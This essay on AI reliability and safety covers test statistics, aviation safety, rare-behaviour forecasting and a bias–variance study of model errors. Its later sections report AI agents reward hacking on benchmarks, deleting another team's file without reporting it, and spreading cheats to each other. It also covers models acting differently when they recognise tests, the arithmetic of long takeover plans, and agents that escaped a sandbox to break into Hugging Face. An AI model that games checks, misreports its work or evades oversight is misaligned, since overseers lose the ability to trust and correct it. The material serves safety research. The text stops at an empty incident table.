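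In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because different programmers find the same cases difficult. Testing can't establish independence for very reliable programs. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could run them for 100 years without seeing a joint failure, conclude that the versions fail independently, and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

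Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also published in 1993. They used Bayesian statistics, a method for updating beliefs based on evidence. Suppose someone starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible. After the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). So after a thousand hours without failure, the system has only a 50% chance of lasting the next thousand, and about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting the next billion.

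Littlewood and Strigini accept that other evidence, such as a development process's success on similar products, is useful but not sufficient. They think engineers might build extremely reliable software but would not know that they had until people had used it for a very long time.

Computers have since become much faster. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers could now simulate far more testing. A company can test an AI model even more, because it can run many copies at once. If it could pay for a million copies, they would complete three billion hours of testing in 125 days.

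Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers also have to trust the simulated conditions and the method used to judge whether an output was a failure. With AI agents, another language model often does this judging. If it misses half of the failures, n tests with no recorded failures support an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n. If it misses every failure of one kind, the tests put no upper bound on the rate of those failures.

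Littlewood and Strigini deny that there is a fixed figure, such as 1 in 10,000, below which nobody can demonstrate a failure rate, though other writers often cite them as having shown this. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. A reactor's shutdown program with a few lines of code, for example, is much easier to assess than an air traffic control network.

### How airliners became so safe

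Airliners seem to meet the one-in-a-billion target, even though nobody can demonstrate this in advance by testing. Downer (2017) tries to explain this in *The Aviation Paradox*, a study of how regulators assess dangerous technologies. Officially, regulators test an aircraft's components and combine the results in a calculation that allows for redundancy. Downer argues that these tests are too unlike real flight to support such precise claims. To test whether an engine can survive a bird strike, for example, engineers fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, and experts still argue about what kind of bird to use, how many and at what speed.

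Downer argues that airliners are safe because manufacturers change them very slowly and learn from every accident. Two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954 because cracks had started at the corners of their square windows, a weakness that pressure tests had failed to reveal. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Manufacturers waited until air forces had used electronic flight controls for decades before putting them in passenger aircraft. A new airliner is therefore so similar to earlier ones that regulators can judge it largely by how the earlier ones performed over many millions of hours.

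Concorde differed greatly from earlier airliners, with a new wing shape, new alloys and a much higher cruising altitude. Only 14 entered service, and together they made about 50,000 flights, one of which ended in a fatal crash in 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash is weak evidence for a crash rate, but it doesn't support the idea that regulators can predict the safety of a radically new design.

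Engineers also try to limit the damage a failure does. *AC 25.1309-1A*, guidance that the FAA, the American aviation regulator, issued in 1988, lists techniques such as safety margins, designs that direct a failure along a less harmful path, and procedures for the crew to follow afterwards. The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), still presents its methods as a supplement to engineers' judgement.

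The aviation industry does not require a demonstrated failure rate for software. Littlewood and Strigini quote a certification document that states that no available method produces a trustworthy figure, so it calls for good development practice and thorough records instead. They thought this provided far less assurance than such systems need. But Strigini (2025), in *A brief update on inevitable doubt*, acknowledges that scheduled air travel has turned out to be "remarkably safe".

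British nuclear regulators took a different approach, which seems more useful for AI. In guidelines from the early 1990s, they told engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it was. A power station therefore had to have separate protection as well. The assumption also made the software's target testable, since 30,000 trials without a failure are enough to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

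A government could take the same approach to a chatbot that might help someone make a biological weapon. It could assume the chatbot will sometimes fail, and so require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, instead of asking the developer to prove a one-in-a-billion failure rate. The screening would have to work even against a customer whom the chatbot had taught to evade it, or the two safeguards would fail together.

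The AI industry can't easily build up experience slowly, as aviation did. A popular model may handle more requests in a day than Concorde made flights in 27 years, but companies replace their models every few months, and the replacement can behave quite differently. So a good record for one model is only weak evidence about the next.

Rules alone may not fix this. A panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because someone had left out the bolts. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer argued that aviation's record depended on managers who were willing to delay or give up profitable innovations, and that no regulator could fully define which changes were small enough to be safe. AI companies racing each other have strong reasons not to wait.

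### When use differs from testing

The rule of three works only if the tests are like a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If a hospital tests its assistant on 10,000 adults' records and then introduces it on the children's ward, the bound of 3 in 10,000 does not apply there, because none of the tests covered children.

Even a small gap in the tests can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose that 99% of a model's uses resemble the tests and 1% don't. After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate is at most 0.03% in the familiar 99%, but it could be as high as 100% in the rest. The overall bound therefore rises from 0.03% to about 1.03%. At a billion uses a day, that is an increase from 300,000 possible failures a day to more than ten million. Another million tests of the familiar kind would still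 leave the bound above 1%.

Some shifts are accidental, as when a disease appears that was not in the test data. Others happen when the system improves, because people give a more capable model harder and more important work. Attackers cause shifts on purpose by looking for requests that the testers missed and then telling other people about them. A powerful system could also change its own surroundings, for instance by inventing technologies that did not exist during testing.

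Developers can reduce accidental differences between test conditions and real use by testing on samples of real use and by releasing a model to a few customers first. These methods work less well against attackers, who may wait for the full release. They also can't reproduce a situation that arises only once a system has a great deal of power.

Testing is especially difficult when a system can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Drivers who slow down only for speed cameras will have a perfect record at every camera, and adding more cameras of the same kind won't reveal how they drive elsewhere. Suppose a model recognises 99% of its tests and behaves well in all of those. If it passes 10,000 tests, only 100 of them are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, so the upper bound on its failure rate there is 3% rather than 0.03%. If the model recognises every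 test, the results put no upper bound on that rate.

A model can behave better in tests than in real use without intending to deceive anyone. It might have learned in training to take extra care with questions that look like a test. A safe model and a model that is only good at recognising tests can both have a clean record, so researchers need other evidence. They can make tests harder to tell from real use, monitor the model after release, or try to understand its internal workings well enough to predict what it will do. Monitoring helps only if people can survive and correct the first serious failure.

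### Achiam and Byrnes on engineering practice

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks AI safety researchers should rely much more on what other engineers know. In 2021 Achiam called their wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of otherwise very clever people had ever made. A year later Achiam called for a specification, hundreds of pages long, of how a system should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable.

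Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, replied in the essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He had spent about six years at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. The engineers knew exactly what each device had to do and what heat, vibration and radiation it had to withstand. They also understood each device well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts.

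When the engineers tested the instrument, they took many measurements and compared them with their predictions, rather than recording only whether it passed. Even a successful test could therefore reveal something they had overlooked. This lets them avoid the limits of the rule of three, which uses only the number of passes and failures. The instrument worked the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, although nobody could have tested it there beforehand.

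Byrnes doubts that anyone can yet do the same for an AGI. Suppose an AGI's job were to found and run a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how Amazon should run its cloud computing business, because no such business existed. People would want an AGI because it could do things nobody had thought of, so nobody could write down in advance what it should do.

But Byrnes also thinks AGI needs this kind of engineering more than anything else does. The first time AGIs can take power permanently, they will have to behave well, because people will not get a second try. Perhaps a specification could describe an AGI's motives instead of its actions, but Byrnes admits not knowing what that would look like or how to test it.

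The two therefore agree that the practices are valuable, but disagree about whether long specifications would make them work for AGI. Achiam seems to be right about systems with a limited job. A hospital can require every summary to include all recorded allergies, and can check that it does. One reader of the essay pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, covering topics from medical advice to requests for bioweapons. That experience makes Achiam's approach look natural, but it comes from systems that people can still supervise and correct.

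Another reader would use the same methods for narrower goals, such as getting a model to resist a particular kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compares this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. That work is better than nothing, but the car could still fail when someone drives it fast in cold rain. On this view, language models can become very reliable at familiar tasks without becoming robust to unfamiliar conditions.

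#### Specifying only what is forbidden

Several readers suggested that people only need to specify what an AGI must not do, rather than everything it should do. The law already does this for human business owners. One reader recommended Nancy Leveson's system safety methods, in which engineers list the outcomes they want to prevent and the conditions that make those outcomes possible. For example, if lightning would destroy a device, having it outdoors in a thunderstorm already counts as a design failure.

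Byrnes had anticipated this suggestion. An AGI that obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is, while one that obeys the spirit would need only "Don't do bad things." Nobody knows how to ensure either kind of obedience.

This is a strong reply to rules that the AGI has to interpret for itself, but a weaker one to limits that people impose from outside. One reader proposed a switch, unconnected to any network, that would cut the power to an AGI's data centre. Engineers can make such a switch extremely reliable without understanding the AGI. But the switch would help only if someone noticed the danger in time and the AGI had not already copied itself to another data centre.

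#### Redundancy among many AIs

Another reader, who had worked on high-reliability computer systems, noted that a data centre would run many AIs. If 99.9% of them were aligned, they could restrain the rest, much as a good institution can function reliably with unreliable people.

Butler and Finelli's arithmetic shows that the benefit of redundancy depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose three AIs vote on each action, and each wrongly approves a dangerous one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will approve it about three times in a million. But if they are copies of the same model, an argument that fools one will probably fool them all, and the rate will stay close to 1 in 1,000. Models from different companies might do better, but the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were also written separately and still failed together.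 Unlike faulty flight computers, misaligned AIs might also cooperate. Redundancy is still worth having, but multiplying the probabilities is justified only if there is evidence that the failures are independent.

#### Gradual progress

If AI improves in small steps, developers may be able to test each new system while the stakes are low and correct problems as they appear. Byrnes answers that a huge distribution shift will come at some point anyway, from a safe test environment to a world in which millions of AGIs can act freely. He compares gradual testing to checking whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere by first setting off one a tenth of the size, then two-tenths, and so on.

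The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because physicists could learn a great deal from small explosions if they had a theory of how the heating grows with the size of the bomb and checked it against their measurements each time. Byrnes recommends this in his own account of good engineering. So gradual progress makes AI safer to the extent that researchers can predict how the next system will behave and find out when they are wrong. Without such a theory, a series of harmless tests provides little evidence about the next system.

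### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Researchers have begun to make predictions of this kind for some rare behaviours. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, used small tests to forecast what a model would do over a much larger number of requests.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal nearly every time and dangerous instructions once in a while. Jones and colleagues measure the chance that a request produces a given behaviour, which they call its "elicitation probability", rather than only recording whether the model passed or failed. They can estimate this chance by making the same request many times. For one particular answer, they can also calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even if the model never gives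 that answer.

Most requests have a tiny elicitation probability, and most of the danger comes from the few with the highest. Jones and colleagues found that these highest values tend to grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, then approximately

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that depend on the model and the behaviour. To estimate them, the researchers take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test, convert them to a scale on which the relationship is a straight line, and extend the line. They base this on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century.

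The table shows how this works with invented numbers. Here each tenfold increase in requests reduces −ln Q by a third.

| Number of requests | Chance that the worst one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

If a developer made each of the 1,000 requests once, the model would almost certainly pass every test. But the forecast would still be that a million requests probably include one that makes the model fail about once in 15 attempts.

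#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote up to 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used a small sample to predict the results for a much larger one. When they used 900 requests to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the predictions for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the true value. In the main experiments, which included tests with as few as 100 requests, the figure was 72%. The average error in those experiments was a factor of about 50, so some predictions must have been very inaccurate, though mostly for probabilities that were tiny.

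Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The method underestimated the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the requests instead of the most dangerous few.

The researchers also forecast the chance that a set of requests will produce at least one harmful answer, which can be high even if no single request is likely to produce one.

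In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling it to act as a medical or sales assistant. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option would give it more power, prevent its shutdown or move its files elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an option were wrong by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small test had made the bad option the more likely choice. They caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect how it would act.

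#### What the forecasts assume

The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, so it doesn't deal with distribution shift. It also assumes that the small test reaches far enough into the extremes for the straight-line trend to have begun. The simulated attackers, unlike real ones, did not learn from their failures.

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in requests, but going from a thousand tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. They expect the larger increase to need only a little more extrapolation, because the line is straight on a logarithmic scale. Butler and Finelli's program also roughly followed such a line as its programmers removed bugs, but Butler and Finelli warned that a model that fits moderately rare failures may not fit extremely rare ones. Checking the fit at a billion requests would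 require making about a billion requests.

Developers could instead search for failures directly, for example by having a program rewrite a request until it works. Jones and colleagues note that this can turn up failures so contrived that no user would cause them, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place. They also suggest using their forecasts after release, by tracking the highest elicitation probability among real requests and acting before it becomes dangerous. This would help against misuse, where many people try similar things and near misses are likely to come before a success. It would help much less with a model that behaved well until a rare opportunity arose, because there might be no near misses to measure.

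## Does greater reliability make an AI system safer?

Tests measure how often a system fails at its job, but a system can do its job perfectly and still hurt people, or fail and hurt nobody. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson concluded from her work on software-controlled systems that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has applied her lessons to AI and argues that researchers have confused AI safety with the reliability of models.

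### Leveson's argument

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, uses facial recognition to explain why reliability isn't sufficient for safety. Software that never mistakes a face helps people persecute a minority more effectively. Dobbe uses the AI models that forecast weather for airlines to explain why reliability isn't necessary either. A wrong forecast may cost money, but it seldom endangers a flight because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

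Leveson accepts that reliability was once a good stand-in for safety, because most accidents began with a broken part. In systems that depend on software, an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. She therefore asks engineers to start from hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to an accident if conditions around it are bad enough. For the hospital assistant, one hazard is that a doctor is about to give penicillin to an allergic patient. A summary that leaves out the allergy could lead to this hazard, but a pharmacist's separate check could still prevent the accident.

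*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applied this to a crash in Florida in May 2016. A Tesla on "Autopilot" drove into a lorry crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. American investigators found that the car could not recognise a lorry crossing its path, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Better vision software would have fixed the first problem, but it might have made the second worse, since people have less reason to watch a machine that rarely goes wrong.

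For example, suppose a hospital's AI assistant leaves an allergy out of 2% of patient summaries and nurses catch 95% of these mistakes, so one summary in 1,000 misleads a doctor. Engineers then cut the error rate to 0.5%, but the nurses come to trust the assistant and catch only half of its mistakes. One summary in 400 now misleads a doctor, so patients are worse off even though the assistant makes a quarter as many mistakes. Patients benefit from the improvement only if the nurses still catch more than 80% of the mistakes.

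A system's errors also do more damage when nobody finds out about them. Dobbe describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials who relied partly on a risk-scoring system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families went into debt and some lost their homes. According to Leveson, whoever controls a process needs a goal that includes safety limits, the power to act, a way to observe the results and an accurate picture of how the process works. The Dutch system had no safeguards and no information about what a false accusation did to a family. A more accurate system would have accused fewer innocent families, but it would have been no better at detecting the harm to those it still wrongly accused.

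### Is "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction?

Dobbe wrote the 2025 paper in reply to the *International AI Safety Report*, in which 96 experts warned that no current method reliably prevents even plainly unsafe outputs from general-purpose models. Dobbe thinks they were wrong to treat safety as a matter of what the model outputs, and ends the paper by calling "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

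Part of the case is that safety depends on the whole system and its setting, so nobody can call a model safe on its own. That seems right, but it doesn't make the phrase a contradiction. By the same reasoning, nobody can call a model unsafe on its own, and whether someone can build a safe system around it remains open. Dobbe's own example suggests this is sometimes possible. If an airline can fly safely with forecasts that are sometimes wrong, a hospital may be able to work safely with a general model that is sometimes wrong.

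The other part of the case is complexity. Leveson writes of a "curse of flexibility" in software. Steel and concrete limit what a bridge designer can attempt, but programmers can keep adding functions until nobody understands what the software should do, or even what it shouldn't. Dobbe considers large AI models the extreme case. Even their developers can't explain how they work inside, and companies build products on models that others trained, so the people who understand a hospital, for example, have little say over the model it uses.

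This supports a more modest conclusion, which Dobbe also draws. Asked whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe, Dobbe answers, "In some ways, yes," and suggests that for many safety-critical uses the logical choice is a simpler model that engineers can analyse. That is good advice if the simpler model performs the task well enough. But a model built for a single task can still perform it badly, as Epic's sepsis tool did when it missed two-thirds of the cases.

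Dobbe's worry applies more strongly to agents, because people can rely less on a model's surroundings to keep it safe when it can do more by itself. A weather forecast can't do anything by itself, and it goes to a trained cockpit crew. An agent with internet access can act outside the system designed around it, and anyone can put an open-weight model into surroundings its developers never considered.

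### Reliable at what?

A misaligned system can reliably achieve what it pursues while failing at its intended job, like the agent in a racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. In the table below, "reliable" means that a system consistently achieves whatever it is actually pursuing.

Two essays give examples of systems that pursue roughly the right thing. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 270 million miles with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. *AI's Reliability Gap* (Witkin, 2026) cites a benchmark based on real clients' tax questions. The best model, GPT-5.5 Pro, was right 78% of the time on a single try, but it was right on five tries in a row only 29% of the time. Since 0.78⁵ is about 29%, its mistakes seem to fall on different questions each time.

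| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | Waymo's taxis, which crash much less often than human drivers | The racing agent, which collected points on every run and never finished |
| **Unreliable** | GPT-5.5 Pro on tax work, right once 78% of the time and five times running 29% | The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face but hid their tracks badly |

Greater reliability does not move a system from the right-hand column to the left. It would help the tax model's users, but it would have made the Hugging Face intruders harder to catch if their goals had stayed the same.

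A reliable, aligned system can still be unsafe. Facial recognition that does exactly what a repressive police force wants is reliable and aligned, like the taxis, but it does harm because its users intend it to.

Reliability makes a misaligned system less dangerous in one respect, because consistent misbehavior is easier to detect. If a system misbehaves on every run, its developers will see it in the first test, but they could easily miss a rare fault. This benefit is lost if the system consistently behaves well during tests and misbehaves at other times.

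The effect on safety also depends on what the engineers improve. Training a model to finish long tasks reliably helps it pursue any goal, good or bad. Limiting its permissions, keeping logs that it can't alter and requiring a person to approve irreversible actions will reduce the damage in all four cells. Many of the organisations that Pan and colleagues studied use such limits because their agents make mistakes, but a limit on what an agent can delete works just as well when the agent is trying to cause harm. A funder who is worried about misalignment therefore has good reason to fund these safeguards, and much less reason to fund training on long tasks.

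### Does unreliability protect against a takeover?

Skorburg argues that the gap between what models can do and what they do dependably is now the main protection against an AI takeover, because any takeover would require AIs reliable enough to carry it out.

An AI that made itself indispensable to officials would have to keep up an effective strategy despite setbacks and opposition. One that ran a criminal organisation would have to escape detection for months or years. Another might behave well until it could seize power, but it would then need robots that didn't depend on human supply chains. An AI that tried to take over all the world's computers at once would have to succeed on every one.

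Witkin reaches the same conclusion from tests of office work. On a benchmark of long, realistic projects, the top model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of them. In another test, models solved 75% to 89% of tasks within three tries when they had all the information they needed, but only 4% to 24% when researchers held back something that a sensible employee would have asked about. Witkin doubts that models with such records could carry out the thousands or even millions of exact, high-stakes steps that a takeover would involve.

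These results come from models released by mid-2026, and some newer ones are more consistent. Witkin expects reliability to keep improving more slowly than capability, but admits that nobody can predict this with confidence.

#### The arithmetic of long plans

Suppose a plan has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single error makes the whole plan fail. If errors are independent, the plan succeeds with probability pⁿ.

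| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has almost no chance of completing a plan of 1,000 steps. The protection that this unreliability provides would disappear abruptly as agents improved. At 99.9% the chance would be more than a third, and at 99.99% it would be about 90%.

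The formula also assumes that the agent never corrects an error. People working on long projects make mistakes all the time and fix most of them. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, a success rate of 99% per step effectively becomes 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. A reader of Witkin's essay made this point about software companies, which produce fairly dependable programs with unreliable programmers because other people test and review the code. Separate AI models could do each of these jobs.

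Some errors can't be repaired, however. If security staff notice an AI copying itself to another company's servers, the AI can't make them forget it. An agent's chance of completing a plan depends on how many steps it can't retry. An agent that is right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step plan about 95% of the time if it can retry all but five of the steps until it succeeds.

Errors may not be independent either. An agent that gets every step wrong in one run out of 100 and makes no mistakes in the others still averages 99% per step, but it completes the 100-step plan 99% of the time. Real models fall somewhere between this agent and one whose errors are independent. The tax model's mistakes look almost random, while GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors on simple questions are nearly always on the same ones. A plan that avoided Astra's weak points would succeed much more often than the formula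 predicts.

Copies of an AI could also make many attempts. If ten copies each have an independent 37% chance of succeeding, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. But people would probably notice some of the failures and start to resist, which would make later attempts harder. The formula leaves out this resistance, which may matter more for a takeover than the agent's own mistakes.

Unreliability is an obstacle to an AI takeover today, but how much of an obstacle depends on how many steps in a takeover allow no mistakes, and nobody knows that. AI companies are also trying to make their systems more reliable, because their customers want agents that can work for a long time without supervision. A funder who refused to improve the hospital assistant in order to keep AI unreliable would make its summaries worse without reducing the risk of a takeover.

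Skorburg doesn't expect the gap to stay open, and worries more about what people will do to close it. Organisations will rebuild their work around AI in ways that are hard to reverse, which adds to accumulative risk. The gap also doesn't protect anyone from unreliable agents that people have connected to weapons or power stations, where a single error could cause a catastrophe. Skorburg thinks a recoverable catastrophe of this kind is likely.

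### Accidents or wrong goals?

Takeover scenarios assume that a capable AI will consistently pursue the wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether capable models instead fail mostly by acting inconsistently, in ways that serve no goal.

They divided each model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

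Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance measures how much its behaviour changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose two machines should each heat a room to 20 degrees. One always heats it to 22, and the other heats it to 18 on half the days and 22 on the rest. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first machine's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the first machine scores 0 and the second scores 1.

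The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models on programming tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For most tasks they collected at least 30 answers to each question.

In every setting, the models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

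The effect of a model's size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

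Averaging several answers made the errors more consistent. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for an agent, because it can't repeat an action such as deleting a file and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In a summary of the work, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They also think their results make it relatively more urgent to study the misalignment that arises when developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, because a model can pursue such a goal very consistently. Their experiments didn't test this,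 because the tasks all had clear right answers.

#### What critics said

The study drew sharp criticism, much of it about the word "incoherence". In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM pointed out that the measure is only the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as extremely incoherent despite hardly ever being wrong, so the measure doesn't show whether a model could carry out a harmful plan. RobertM also objected that bias can come from ignorance rather than the pursuit of a goal, as when a model always chooses the same wrong answer to a chemistry question.

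In the discussion of RobertM's essay, one of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested the more exact "cross-sample error-consistency". The researchers also accepted that they had overstated some of the implications for superintelligence, especially in the summary, which they revised. They stood by the main result and argued that if a powerful model's remaining errors are mostly variance, any unintended goal it pursues will differ between copies and change over time, which makes it less dangerous.

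RobertM also objected that the study assumes no AI will deliberately hide its aims. The researchers replied that such an AI would show up as bias, since it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. But the bias would appear only if the AI acted on its aims while being measured, not if it answered science questions honestly and waited for a better opportunity.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer attempts may produce more varied answers because of the questions, whatever model is answering. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can be found for almost any answer. The experiment comparing long and short attempts can't rule out this alternative explanation.

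An agent can be dangerous without being very coherent. One reader in the discussion of *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* remarked that humans often sabotage themselves and still control the fate of gorillas. An AI that wasted half its effort could still defeat opponents if it was clever enough.

The study is useful evidence about how models from 2025 went wrong on long tasks, and it gives some reason to expect accidents as well as deliberate scheming. It offers little evidence about whether a takeover could succeed, because that depends on a model's total error, which companies are working hard to reduce, and hardly at all on how the error divides into bias and variance.

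### Cheating is not a lack of skill

The badly chosen goals that Hägele and colleagues warned about are already common. Developers often train and test agents with automatic checks, and an agent can learn to pass the check without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. The racing agent is an old example. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often current agents engage in reward hacking.

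Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the company repeated each variant five times and counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that defeated the task's purpose, or ignored a limit it should have respected. In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

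| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures are fairly rough. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, but uncertainty of this size could not explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

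Comparing models' cheating rates with their consistency on the simple questions in *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that more reliable models are sometimes, but not always, more honest. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model on those questions and also cheated least. Gemini 4 Neon was clearly more consistent than Claude Fable 5.2 but cheated about twice as often.

A cheating agent often passes the check, which an agent that merely lacked skill would fail. Some cases are less clear, and the agent that deleted another team's file may just have been careless. But Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found strong evidence that lack of skill isn't the whole explanation. He gave 22 models cybersecurity tasks and examined each attempt. When he warned the models that cheating would count as failure and listed what they must not do, the cheating rate fell from 33% to 8.5%. A warning can't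 give a model a skill it lacks, so most of the cheating must have depended on something other than ability. Eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and some of the warnings made four models cheat more.

The same experiment shows that counting successes can overstate reliability. Without the instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so more than a third of the passes came from cheating. For some models, cheating multiplied the score by as much as five. A developer who selected the model with the highest pass rate, or trained it to pass more often, could end up with a model that is better at cheating. Asking a model whether it cheated may not help. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on similar tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports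 that most of them would not admit to cheating.

Cheating also spreads between agents, which makes it less likely that a group of AIs will correct each other's errors. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated. Of the agents that had seen a teammate get away with cheating, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

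Rejecting cheats didn't stop agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had previously seen only an empty record. A company that uses AI reviewers to make its agents more reliable would therefore also have to hide rejected work from the other agents.

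## Is catastrophic AI risk still speculative?

People who call catastrophic AI risk "speculative" may mean that such a catastrophe has never happened, that nobody can explain how it would happen, or that nobody has a usable probability for it. A risk can be speculative in one of these senses and not in the others. A nuclear war between great powers has never happened and has no agreed probability, but everyone knows how it would kill people, and hardly anyone calls the risk speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly use the word to mean that nobody has a usable probability.

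No AI system has yet caused society-wide harm, but records left by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 show how a loss of control could begin.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent must break into software and retrieve hidden data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately, in isolated environments without internet access. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its public products to see the models' full abilities. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

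The trouble had started two months earlier, while OpenAI was still training the research model. The table combines OpenAI's account with details from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
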